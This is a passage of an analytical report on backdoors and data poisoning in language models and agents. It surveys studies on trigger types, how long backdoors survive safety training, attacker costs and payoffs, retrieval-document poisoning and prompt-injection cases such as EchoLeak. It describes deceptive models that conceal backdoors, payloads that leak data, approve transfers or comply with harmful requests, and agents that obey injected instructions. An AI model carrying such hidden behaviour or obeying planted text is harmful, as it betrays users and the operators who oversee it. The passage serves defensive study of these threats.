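Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the claims about companies. Gibberish poison, which is the easiest to plant in experiments, may therefore be the most likely to be removed in practice.

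### Cheap poison, restricted access

Fine-tuning data is a smaller target, and preparing the poison costs little. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) puts the computing cost of one attack, on a small test case, at $75 to $150. The number of poisoned examples needed is also modest. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to make a small agent misuse its tools when a trigger appeared. None worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half the data, and success became common at about 1,000.

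The difficulty for an attacker is getting access to the training data. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 71.6% said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and only 4.7% reported that outsiders could both access the training data and send the finished model an input, such as a trigger. Research papers had assumed much more access. In a review of 32 backdoor papers, mostly about images, 20 had the attacker alter 10% to 30% of the training data.

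He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, make the same criticism of work on language models. Most papers assume the attacker can change the developer's data, but developers treat that data as valuable, clean it before use and rarely publish it. He and colleagues add that an attacker who poisons one stage normally cannot control the later ones, which may undo the poisoning.

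The criticism is strong for fine-tuning data but weaker for web data, where Graf and colleagues have since measured the access that earlier papers assumed. The share of the data an attacker can alter also matters less if a few hundred documents are enough to plant a backdoor. Outsiders may still be able to alter closed data at its source, since about two in five of the practitioners who kept their data closed took at least some of it from public sources.

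The survey dates from 2023 and covers every kind of AI, including car systems and medical software, so its percentages are a poor guide to language models today. Souly and colleagues note that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have hardly studied whether this is practical. Such an attacker would spend very little on computing compared with getting someone hired or bribed.

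### Number or percentage

Researchers disagree about whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data matters more. Souly and colleagues repeated their test in fine-tuning and again found that the number mattered most. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. The *SilentCall* experiments support this finding. But in *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that the share mattered more. They used ordinary-looking answers to give models a hidden bias in favour of a religion, a country or a politician. Training on 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as training on 4,000 out of 10,000, so doubling the number while keeping the share at 40% didn't help.

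The kind of behaviour being planted may explain the difference. If the trigger is a rare phrase, clean examples almost never contain it, so training on them does little to correct the model's response to it. A general fondness can influence the answer to almost any open question, so each clean answer pulls the model back towards normal, and the attacker needs more poisoned examples as the clean data grows. Draganov and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples only in the version without a trigger. They also built a version in which the fondness appeared when the user mentioned a certain subject, but they always poisoned 25,000 of its 50,000 examples, a share an outsider is unlikely to control. Varying the share in that version would be a good test of this explanation.

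*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) suggests that adding clean data can weaken a backdoor, even one with a narrow trigger, when the fixed number of poisoned examples is barely enough to plant it. The researchers trained models to answer one particular user in German. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data eventually weakened the behaviour. With 1,500, the highest rate of the behaviour in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even among 400,000 clean examples.

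If this is right, an attacker who uses a rare trigger needs to poison only a little of the training data, but somebody then has to put the trigger in the model's input. Using a broad topic as the trigger avoids that problem because the topic will come up in ordinary use, but the attacker probably has to poison a much larger share of the data to tie a behaviour to it.

### Offering an altered model

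An attacker who alters an open-weight model avoids most of these problems. Nobody filters the poisoned examples, because the attacker does the training, and the attacker can test the backdoor before releasing the model. The method also suits companies' practice of fine-tuning third-party models, which 48.1% of respondents reported in the survey by Grosse and colleagues. That is roughly ten times the share whose own data and model were both open to outsiders.

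Attracting users to a backdoored model is harder. A stranger's altered copy of an open-weight model has to compete with the original, which is free and trusted. The coding tool Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and had no need for an altered copy. Criminals have uploaded malicious files to model hubs, so some are willing to try. A supplier whose models people already use doesn't have this problem, and could add a backdoor without poisoning anyone's data.

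Companies that adopt an altered model may damage the backdoor without knowing it is there. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor into models that fix software, then trained them as an honest developer would. Before that training, the attack succeeded on all triggered inputs. After fine-tuning on ordinary programming tasks, it succeeded on 20% in a model with 7 billion parameters and 7% in one with 30 billion. Subsequent reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results, left the rates almost unchanged, at 20% and 8%.

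The attacker in that study knew what kind of work the developer would do but had not seen the developer's data. When the researchers prepared the backdoor to last, 76% of attacks on the smaller model and 36% on the larger one still worked after both stages. A carefully made backdoor may therefore survive training that mostly removes an ordinary one. The attack on the larger model had another drawback, because with either version of the backdoor the model solved far fewer programming tasks than the original.

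A company that suspects a backdoor has a better defence than ordinary fine-tuning. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that does not require knowing the trigger. The defender installs a second, harmless backdoor and then trains the model to stop responding to it, in the hope that the unknown one disappears as well. In 115 experiments on a small agent, installing the harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the training that followed removed nearly all of the rest. The method takes two more fine-tuning runs, which need little compute for a small model, but a company that suspects nothing has no reason to do them.

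### What later training removes

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, provided the first strong evidence that a backdoor could survive safety training. They trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave one year as the date and vulnerable code when it gave the next. They then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on examples of safe behaviour, rewarding it for answers that people would prefer, and using adversarial training, which involves finding inputs that produce bad behaviour and correcting the model on them. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), none of these methods removed the backdoor, and adversarial training often taught the model to conceal it better.

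The result shows that safety training is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor. It is weaker evidence of what an outside attacker could achieve. Zhang and colleagues point out that *Sleeper Agents* planted the backdoor after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, and that it is unclear whether a real attacker would have that kind of access.

Later experiments have had more mixed results. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters, then gave them standard safety training. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. A trigger could still make the models produce gibberish or repeat confidential instructions, and an attack without a trigger still made them favour certain products or false claims. The gibberish attack lasted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. The fourth attack,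 a backdoor that made the models comply with harmful requests, did not survive the safety training.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted the same kind of backdoor in fine-tuning data, where an attacker should have a better chance. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples, about 90, gave an attack success rate above 90%. The researchers then trained the models on clean data about which answers people prefer, a normal next step for a developer, and the rate fell to nearly zero in every model tested. They describe the backdoor as deactivated rather than erased, so it may not be gone for good.

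These results may be consistent because later training mainly removes the behaviour it covers. Safety training includes many harmful requests and directly penalises a model for complying with them. It includes much less about security holes in code. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives this as a likely reason why the *Sleeper Agents* backdoor survived, since training gave the model little signal to change whatever produced the behaviour. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the developer trained the model on the same kind of programming work in which the backdoor operated, and most of the attack's success disappeared. However, the experiments differ in model size, trigger and amount of poison, so this is only a plausible explanation.

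Souly and colleagues saw a slower decline when they continued pretraining on clean text. Their language-switching backdoor began with a success rate of nearly 100% and weakened over at least 1,700 training steps. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, and they could not explain why. An attacker who posts poisoned text on the open web does not control that mixture and cannot know how much clean text will follow.

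For an attacker hoping to profit, a backdoor that works 7% or 20% of the time may still be worth something. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts at 20% would succeed at least once 89% of the time, since

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

If a trigger works 7% of the time, ten independent attempts have about a 52% chance of at least one success. But real attempts on the same system may well fail together, and each extra attempt gives somebody another chance to notice. The attacker also has to get the trigger to the model ten times instead of once.

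## Who or what supplies the trigger

A backdoor that survives training does nothing until its trigger reaches the model, and it is often unclear who would supply the trigger in a real attack. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, criticize earlier work for leaving unclear who exploits a backdoor and how.

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two cases. In the first, the attacker sends the trigger, and the victim is the company that provides the model. The attacker might want to embarrass the provider or make an agent do damage. In the second, ordinary users are the victims and supply the trigger without knowing it. The trigger is then typically a common word, and the payload misleads anyone who uses it.

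An outsider can also put the trigger in text that the model will read, such as an email or a web page. This method matters most for retrieval systems and agents. Or the trigger can be a circumstance that nobody has to write down, such as the date, the length of the input or a later round of fine-tuning.

| Source of the trigger | Does it arrive? | Does it expose the attacker? | How many victims? |
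|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker | Yes, if the attacker can query the model | The service can log the queries and the account behind them | Only the services that the attacker queries |
| An unwitting user | As often as users happen to supply it | Not when it arrives, but users may notice the payload | Everyone who supplies it |
| Text from an outsider | Only if the model reads the text | The text may remain as evidence | Anyone whose model reads it |
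| A circumstance | Almost always, once the condition holds | Not when it arrives, but many people may notice the payload at once | Potentially every user of the model |

An attacker who lets users or circumstances supply the trigger does not have to be present when the payload runs, but needs some other way to benefit from the result.

### Triggers the attacker sends

An attacker who can query a model can send the trigger at any time and see immediately whether it worked. However, the queries leave records, and the attacker has to spend effort querying each victim's service separately. The backdoor also pays off only if the payload provides something that an ordinary customer of the service could not get.

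An attacker who can send the trigger directly to a model may be able to steal its private training data. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, ICLR 2026) studies such a theft by the supplier of an open-weight model. The supplier releases a model with a backdoor that makes it repeat questions from its training data when it receives a certain instruction. A customer fine-tunes the model on private questions and answers, then offers the result to the public. The supplier sends the instruction to the customer's service, and the model returns questions from the customer's data. The supplier needs no access to the customer's computers or to the fine-tuned weights.

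The researchers tested this on four models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, with 5,000 private examples each time. At best they recovered 76.3% of the questions word for word, or 94.9% when they already knew the questions' opening words. A model without the backdoor also leaks a little. In one comparison, they recovered 9.1% of the questions without the backdoor and 39.6% with it.

It is fairly clear that the supplier gains here, because good questions are expensive to collect. A rival who has them can get answers from a strong commercial model and train a competing product on those answers. The supplier could do this itself or sell the questions.

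Several things have to go right, though. The customer's software must train the model to predict the questions as well as the answers, which Zhang and colleagues say is the default in several popular tools. The supplier must be able to reach the finished model, so a company that uses it only internally is safe from this attack. And the theft takes many queries. The researchers tried 50 to 300 likely opening words and drew 2,000 answers for each word that passed a check. Even for the shortest list, this could mean

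50 × 2,000 = 100,000 answers

At a hypothetical price of $1 per thousand short answers, 100,000 similar requests cost only $100. But a customer who watches for unusual traffic might well notice them. Many of the answers are wrong or only partly right, and the supplier has to sort the real questions from the invented ones without seeing the originals.

Other attackers might want to cost the victim money. In *BadReasoner*, Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025) put a backdoor into five models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In their scenario, a developer downloads a backdoored model and builds a service on it, and the attacker then sends queries containing the trigger. The model reasons for longer than it needs to, and the developer pays for the extra computing. With the trigger present, the backdoored models wrote roughly two to six times as much reasoning as clean ones. Their answers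 were about as accurate, and considerably more accurate on one set of mathematics problems.

The subtitle of the paper promises "fun or profit", but the experiments do not include any profit. The largest average increase was 654 tokens per question. If a million tokens cost the victim $10 (an invented price), each query does

654 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.00654

of damage, and the attacker has to send about 1.5 million queries to run up a bill of $10,000. If the service charges by the token, the attacker pays for them too. Models that reason at greater length could make the attack more efficient. If a model normally wrote 10,000 tokens and the trigger made it write 50,000, about 25,000 queries would do the same damage, although nobody has shown that the increase stays proportional at that length.

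The attacker receives none of this money. A competitor might benefit from the victim's losses, and an extortionist could demand payment to stop, as criminals who flood websites with traffic already do. But anyone able to send a million queries doesn't need a backdoor to burden a service. Yi and colleagues list earlier attacks that make models produce very long outputs through specially written prompts or prompt injection. They argue that a backdoor is harder to notice because the answers stay correct and relevant. That may be true of a single answer, but the developer would still see a higher bill.

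### Triggers that users supply

Honest users can also set off a backdoor that raises costs. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) trained four models to summarise documents and poisoned 2% of the examples that asked for a brief summary. With the trigger present, summaries of legal cases were 6.2 to 7.3 times as long as they should have been, and summaries of news articles were 1.6 to 2.3 times as long. The extra text was accurate. In one version the trigger was an ordinary way of asking for a short summary, and other phrases with the same meaning also set off the backdoor, so users would trigger it all the time.

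The bill rises by less than the length of the answer, because users also pay for the text they send. Li and colleagues note that Anthropic typically charges five times as much for a token of output as for a token of input. Take a document of 1,000 tokens whose summary grows from 100 tokens to 700, and count the price of one input token as one unit:

normal bill = 1,000 + (100 × 5) = 1,500 units

triggered bill = 1,000 + (700 × 5) = 4,500 units

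The user pays three times as much, and the money goes to whoever sells access to the model. In the paper's scenario, the attacker controls only some of the training data and so earns nothing. A rival might hope to drive customers away, which is close to the aim of undermining the model as a business that Li and colleagues describe. A provider could profit by poisoning its own model, but it could make answers longer without a trigger. Users who ask for a short summary and receive a long one can also see that something is wrong without finding an error in it.

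A topic is a more promising trigger for an attacker who wants to sell something, because it can pick out the users worth reaching. Someone who asks a chatbot about mattresses may be about to buy one. A model with a topic-triggered bias like the one Draganov and colleagues planted would give that user a biased recommendation, and the attacker, or a business that pays the attacker, would get some extra sales without ever contacting the model. The sales may not be large, since the forum member who already controlled many of a chatbot's sources had gained no traffic from them.

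Users can also supply a trigger through their tone. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models to give harmful answers when a violent request came with an expression of anger. They wanted the backdoor to respond to anger in general, so they tested it on angry wording that had not appeared in training. With 10% of the training data poisoned, a model with 8 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 85.6% of these requests. When the backdoor was instead trained on one rare word, the rate was 51.2% on the unseen angry wording and 87.4% when the rare word was present.

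The model with the anger trigger also gave harmful answers to 28.1% of the ordinary test inputs, so it was hardly safe even in normal use, and its owner would have reason to investigate without knowing about the trigger. The payload helps angry people who want to hurt someone. That might suit an attacker who wants to cause harm, but it is hard to see how anyone would make money from it.

### Reach against secrecy

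When users supply the trigger, the attacker has to choose how common it should be. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted words in three collections of chatbot conversations. The table gives the share of rounds (a user's message and the model's reply) in which a word appears at least once, and the corresponding daily count for a service that handles a million rounds a day.

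| Word | Share of rounds | Rounds per day, out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| "explain" | 5.3% to 5.7% | 53,000 to 57,000 |
| "inflation" | 0.17% to 0.25% | 1,700 to 2,500 |
| "axolotl" | 0.002% to 0.005% | 21 to 46 |

A common trigger reaches more people, but more people can also notice the payload. Suppose that each time the payload runs, there is a chance d that somebody traces the problem to the model and the owner withdraws it. If d never changes, the payload runs on average

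1 ÷ d

times before that happens, however common the trigger is. If d is 0.1%, the average is 1,000 times. A trigger as common as "explain" would get there in less than half an hour, and one as rare as "axolotl" in about a month. On these assumptions the common trigger earns the attacker the same amount, only sooner.

In practice d would probably be higher for a common trigger. Thousands of people who get a strange answer on the same day will discuss it, whereas thirty people may each assume it is an ordinary mistake. The owner's tests may also catch a common trigger before release. Among 10,000 ordinary test inputs, a trigger as common as "explain" would appear about 550 times, while one as rare as "axolotl" would most likely not appear at all.

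The risk with a rare trigger is that the model goes out of use first. If the owner replaces the model after ten days, a trigger that appears 30 times a day has had only 300 chances. The expected number of times the payload runs is then

[1 − (1 − d)³⁰⁰] ÷ d = (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) ÷ 0.001 ≈ 259

or about a quarter of what the attacker could have had. A less popular service makes this worse. With 10,000 rounds a day, the same trigger would appear about once every three days.

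A rare trigger seldom goes off by accident, but an odd word stands out to someone who reads the training data or filters the inputs. Dutta and colleagues used a language model to score how unusual a text is, and found that adding a rare word raised the score by 59%, while their angry phrases raised it by 2.7%. An attacker can therefore choose a trigger common enough to look natural in the data, but it will go off more often.

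The trade-off nearly disappears if the trigger is rare among users in general but constant for one victim, as a person's voice is. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) put backdoors into speech models, which turn recordings into text or pass them to a language model. The payload was meant to run whenever a chosen person spoke, whatever they said. For the main target, it ran on 90.2% of new recordings in one speech-recognition model and 97.0% in another. It also ran on 1.7% and 0% of the test recordings of other people. Two minutes of real recordings of the target were enough, and the attacker needed no access to the system afterwards.

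In one test, the payload added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the transcript of the target's speech. One speech model did this for 93.2% of recordings. The researchers gave these transcripts to agents in a simulated bank, and the agents made the transfer in 48% to 82% of cases, depending on the agent's model. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of roughly 45% to 77%. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, and current ones may behave differently.

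The gain from this attack is obvious, and the attacker can choose a rich target. But the target has to use the compromised speech model with an agent that can move money without approval, and the attacker needs a way to keep the bank from reversing the transfer. The trigger was also less reliable in other conditions. Success in the basic test ranged from 49.9% to 67.7% for four other targets, and telephone-quality recordings cut it to 53.2% for the main target. Among other people's voices, those similar to the target's set off the payload more often, up to 10.9% of the time for one target. Two models that combine speech and language were much worse at telling people apart, and produced the payload on 19% and 26% of one collection of other people's recordings. Krčo and colleagues point out that such errors make the backdoor more likely to be discovered.

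### Triggers that come from circumstances

If the trigger is a date, it will certainly arrive, and tests that finish before then may miss the backdoor. But a model has no clock, so it can react to the date only if the date is in its input, as in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment. Once the date comes, the payload runs for everyone whose input includes it, so the owner is likely to find out quickly. A date trigger might therefore suit a saboteur who needs only one day of damage better than a thief who wants a steady income.

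The length of the input is a less predictable trigger. In *MetaBackdoor*, published in May 2026, Wen and colleagues trained models to behave differently once the input passed a certain length. No particular word is necessary, so a user can set off the payload by continuing a conversation. In one experiment, the payload was an instruction to email the whole conversation to the attacker. The model produced a correct instruction in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 75% of those longer than 700. The longest group had only 32 conversations, and the researchers counted a leak as correct if its first 30 tokens matched the conversation.

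Wen and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The emails would go out only if the surrounding software carried out the model's instructions without asking for confirmation. If it did, the attacker would receive many conversations, since 700 tokens is only about 500 words of English. Most would be worthless, and someone would have to search them for passwords or secrets, although language models have made that easier. Emails from so many users to one unfamiliar address would also be easy to spot in a company's records.

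The backdoor was fairly easy to plant on a simpler task, sorting texts into categories, where 90 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 91%. In the version triggered by any input over a certain length, adding 100 long examples with correct answers lowered success only slightly, to 94.9%. This seems to count against the idea that a broad trigger needs a lot of poison. But ordinary training data could contain many thousands of long inputs with normal answers, and the experiment does not show how those would affect the backdoor. A related backdoor's success rate fell to about 40% after the researchers fine-tuned the model on unrelated work.

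Fine-tuning usually weakens a backdoor, but in *Watch Your Steps* (ICLR 2026), Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues used it as the trigger. They altered small models so that unwanted behaviour appeared only after somebody else had fine-tuned them on harmless data. The attacker does not need to know what data the victim will use. In one version, meant to advertise a company, the models mentioned its name in 0.3% of answers before fine-tuning and in up to 65.3% afterwards. In another, a fine-tuned model complied with 94.7% of harmful requests, compared with 24.2% for an untampered model after the same fine-tuning.

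Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the attack works under most realistic settings, but their results vary widely. After fine-tuning on one general set of instructions, the advertising rate stayed below 1%. They also tried different training settings, which a real attacker could not choose, on the smaller of their two advertising models. With the original settings, the advertised name appeared in 12.7% to 43.6% of answers, depending on the data. With LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that uses fewer computing resources because it changes only a small set of added weights, the range was 0.2% to 8.8%. Changing how far each training step moved the weights brought the rate below 5% for every dataset. They tested no model with more than 3 billion parameters.

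The advertising payload benefits whoever wants the publicity, but it is hard to hide. After fine-tuning, it affects answers to every user, and a company that read ten answers from the worst-affected model would almost certainly see the advertised name. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the behaviour appears within a few hundred training steps, so a company can find it early by testing the model again after fine-tuning, but would miss it by testing only the original model. Tests of the original model would also miss a backdoor triggered by quantisation, which stores weights less precisely so that a model can run on cheaper hardware. Earlier researchers had already used quantisation as a trigger.

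### When the model writes the trigger itself

In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, from October 2026, the trigger is a word in the model's own earlier answer. The attacker asks a harmless question that is likely to produce the word. Once the word is in the conversation, the attacker makes a harmful request and the model complies. Neither of the attacker's messages needs to contain the trigger, so a filter that checks only what users type can miss it.

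Zhang, Guan and colleagues tested this on four models. In the main experiment, the first question produced the trigger word between 22% and 65% of the time, and when the word appeared, 84% to 100% of the harmful requests succeeded. The researchers chose questions that sometimes failed so they could also check that the model still refused when the word was absent. With better questions, the word appeared nearly every time. They tested only conversations in which the harmful request came straight after the answer containing the word, so the effect of a longer gap is unknown.

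When the model produces the trigger word in response to an attacker's question, the attacker is still the source, so the model does not count as a fifth one. The economics depend on whose action brings the trigger about. The attacker needs access to the service and an account, and leaves a record of the queries, just as when sending a trigger directly. If an honest user's question happened to produce the same word, the user would be the source. This would usually go unnoticed, because the payload has no effect until somebody makes a harmful request.

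The other experiments also show that one trigger can have more than one source, so the four sources classify attacks better than they classify triggers. Wen and colleagues used input length to make a model reveal the private instructions its owner had given it. The success rate rose from 15% when the input was four tokens short of the chosen length to 100% when it was three tokens over. An attacker with an account can write a message of the right length and read the result, so in that case the attacker sends the trigger. In the email experiment, length was a circumstance that arose as the user talked. The voice trigger is harder to classify, since the user supplies it by speaking but cannot avoid it by choosing different words.

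An attacker gains little by making a model answer harmful requests, even if the trigger works every time. As Gloaguen and colleagues note, people have already fine-tuned open-weight models to remove their restrictions and released the results. Anyone who wants only the answers can download one of those, without poisoning a model or leaving queries in someone else's records. The backdoor is worth more if it opens a service that runs a much more capable model or has access to something private.

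## Retrieval systems, agents and automated screening

In some systems, an attacker can put the trigger in text that the model reads automatically. A shop's chatbot may answer from customers' reviews, a support assistant reads every ticket, and recruiting software processes every application. Outsiders write this text, and often no employee looks at it before the model does. The attacker needs no account with the service and doesn't have to wait for a user to type the trigger.

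If the model is also an agent, it may act without anyone checking. When a chatbot reads a malicious document and gives a bad answer, someone still has to believe the answer for the attack to work, but an agent can send an email or place an order itself. These systems therefore make it easier for an attacker both to trigger the backdoor and to get a harmful action carried out.

Retrieval systems, agents and automated screening also make rival attacks easier. Anyone who can put a trigger in a product review can also put in a lie or an instruction, and neither requires a backdoor.

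### Poisoning the documents instead of the model

A retrieval system fetches documents that seem relevant to a user's question and gives them to a model to use in its answer. It usually turns the question and each stored text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and picks the few texts whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. Companies can update the documents without retraining the model. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that outsiders can often add documents through ordinary channels, such as a product review or a support ticket, and that one malicious document can affect every user whose question retrieves it.

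If a model has a backdoor, the attacker's document only has to contain the trigger. Otherwise the document itself has to mislead the model, and the effect ends when somebody deletes it. Researchers also call this second attack poisoning, although it changes neither the model nor its training data.

The best-known early attack on documents is *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), named after retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the technical term for answering from retrieved documents. Zou and colleagues chose a wrong answer for each of a set of questions and added five texts per question to a collection of about 2.7 million. The system then gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the questions. The attacker could add texts but could not see the rest of the collection or query the model. The attack works only if the system retrieves the malicious text for the target question and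 the model gives the wrong answer after reading it. Zou and colleagues argue that tampering with the model is hard when it comes from a company like Meta or Google, whereas its documents may come from Wikipedia or the open web.

*AgentPoison* (2024) extended the idea to agents that look up stored examples before they act. When a trigger appeared in a request, the agent retrieved the attacker's examples and followed them. The average success rate was above 80% on each of three agents (for driving, question answering and health records), with less than 0.1% of the stored material poisoned. The paper calls this a backdoor, although the attack doesn't change the model's weights. It also requires a good deal of access, because the attacker must be able to write to the agent's memory or documents and get the trigger into a request.

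### Tests on larger and messier collections

Both results came from favourable conditions. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks on five standard question sets, then repeated the tests after adding more texts that contained the correct answers. The table gives the success rates for one question set.

| Attack | Standard collection | More correct texts | Many more correct texts |
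|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| AgentPoison, adapted to make the system refuse to answer | 99% | 5% | 3% |
| Prompt injection by an attacker who knows the retrieval software | 97% | 14% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG, the strongest attack on the enlarged collections | 88% | 50% | 20% |

The system retrieved five texts for each question. In the standard collection, it usually found only one correct text, which left four places for the attacker. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which introduced CorruptRAG, observes that PoisonedRAG works only when the malicious texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. Adding correct texts removes that majority.

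It is hard to say which column is closest to real use. A company may have one page about its refund policy and forty about its main product, so an attacker could plant a lie about refunds much more easily. Agents that work from stored examples remained highly vulnerable in the same benchmark, though the researchers did not enlarge those agents' collections as they had for the question sets.

Real systems also cut long documents into pieces before storing them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Confundo* that this can split the malicious text, which makes earlier attacks much weaker. Those attacks also assumed that the attacker knew the user's exact question, and slight rewording could halve their success. Better-prepared attackers can recover some of this lost effectiveness. Hu and colleagues trained a model to write malicious text that is less affected by both problems, and under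 realistic conditions it was up to 1.68 times as effective as earlier attacks at producing wrong answers.

Malicious instructions are harder to get retrieved than false claims, because a lie about refunds naturally resembles a question about refunds, while an instruction to send somebody a file doesn't resemble what users ask. Many earlier tests skipped retrieval and gave the instruction directly to the model. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) added ordinary malicious instructions to 11 document collections and found that natural questions never retrieved them. After they tuned the text for retrieval, it nearly always appeared among the top results. Tuning cost as little as $0.21 for each targeted question, and the attacker needed paid access to the embedding model and the ability to add one item to the collection.

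They also tested the whole attack on a group of cooperating agents using GPT-4o, a 2024 model. When a user asked for a summary of emails on a common subject, a single email led the agents to hand over login keys in about 80% of trials. A careful attacker can therefore overcome the barrier that Chang and colleagues describe with very little effort, though it still hinders a careless one.

### Agents with a backdoor in the model

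*Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, February 2024) was the first study devoted to backdoors in agents. In its threat model, the attacker either creates the agent's training data or trains the agent. The main example is a shopping agent that favours one brand of sports shoe. In one version, a user's request for sports shoes triggers the backdoor, and the agent searches only for that brand. In the other, the agent searches normally, and the backdoor is triggered if the brand appears in the search results.

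With 50 poisoned examples, about an eighth of the agent's shopping data, the attack succeeded in 100% of tests when the trigger was in the request and 78% when it was in the search results. With five poisoned examples, the rates were 37% and 17%. Agents without a backdoor picked the brand in 7% to 9% of the tests with the trigger in the search results, so the backdoor accounts for only part of the 17%.

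Fifty examples is far fewer than the 750 or more that *SilentCall* needed to make an agent misuse its tools. Preferring a brand may be easier to teach because a normal agent already does it some of the time. The payload also made purchases match requests less closely, and shoppers who keep getting the wrong size or colour will eventually complain. The score for this match fell from about 65 to 48 when the request was the trigger, and from 64 to 40 when the search results were.

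Yang and colleagues built another backdoor that left the final result correct. It made an agent more likely to use one specific tool when someone asked for a translation. Whoever runs that tool could read the text, and a user who checked the translation would find nothing wrong. To benefit, an attacker would still need to run the tool and find something valuable in what people translate.

The main economic advantage of these backdoors is that ordinary users can trigger all of them. But a brand that wanted the extra sales would first have to poison the training data of an agent that many shoppers use. In the experiments, the attacker had access to the training data from the start.

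#### A trigger in the company's inbox

*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (April 2026) describes how an attack could spread through a company. The attacker supplies a backdoored model, which the company uses in an assistant that reads incoming emails or support tickets. The attacker later sends a message written in the style that triggers the backdoor, and the assistant adds a link the attacker chose to its summary or draft reply. Employees might then pass the link on, or the company might store the text and reuse it.

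The 97% success rate for the study's best trigger came from 200 customer support tickets. The researchers didn't build an email assistant or measure what employees did with its output, so the later steps of the attack are hypothetical. A reply to the attacker's own ticket goes back to the attacker, who gains nothing from the link. The attacker benefits only if an employee follows the link in a summary, or if the company reuses the text in replies to other people. The attacker could also have typed the link into the ticket, but the backdoor makes the link seem to come from the company's own assistant, which might make employees more willing to trust it.

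Some of the other styles were poor triggers. One made a model add the link to 73.5% of ordinary tickets, which a company would notice within a day. The researchers also hid the malicious behaviour in the model's configuration as written instructions, without changing its weights. With the same style as the trigger, this worked on 31.5% of tickets for a small open-weight model and 90% for GPT-4. More capable models followed the hidden instructions more reliably, which would help an attacker who can edit the configuration and doesn't need to train anything.

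A trigger has more chances to be lost when an agent works in several steps. In tests using a GPT model, *BackdoorAgent* found that triggers persisted through an agent's workflow in 44% of attacks on its planning, 60% of attacks through its tools and 78% of attacks through its memory. An attacker who gets a trigger into the first document an agent reads may therefore fail if the agent summarises the document before acting on it.

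### Injection in real products

Prompt injection can work against agents already in commercial use. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and files. The weakness, which they named EchoLeak, let an outsider steal confidential data from a user by sending that user one email. The user didn't have to click on anything, only to keep using Copilot as usual. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, report that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted the assistant by the middle of 2024.

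Microsoft fixed the weakness in May 2025, and Aim Security published it in June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, but Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. EchoLeak worked on a real product, but that doesn't show that a criminal could have made money from it, although stolen company files have obvious uses in extortion.

Developing EchoLeak also took more work than writing one email, because the researchers had to get past several of Microsoft's protections in sequence. Microsoft then fixed the flaw on its own servers for every customer at once. A criminal who had done the same work might have been able to use the attack for months or for only a few days.

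A case from February 2026 took much less skill. According to OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), a BBC journalist published a blog post full of invented facts, and ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI summaries in Google's search results soon repeated them as true. The journalist, Thomas Germain, says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had been told an article on one's own website could be enough. The post contained lies rather than instructions, so this was document poisoning and not prompt injection in the strict sense. There was presumably little else to retrieve on the subject, and lies worked best under those conditions in the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues.

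The table sets these attacks beside the studies of backdoored agents.

| Attack | Access needed in advance | What the attacker does later | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent, Yang and colleagues | Creates the training data or trains the agent | Nothing, if shoppers supply the trigger | 78% to 100% success in tests |
| Ticket assistant, *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* | Supplies the model | Sends a ticket | At least 97% with the best trigger |
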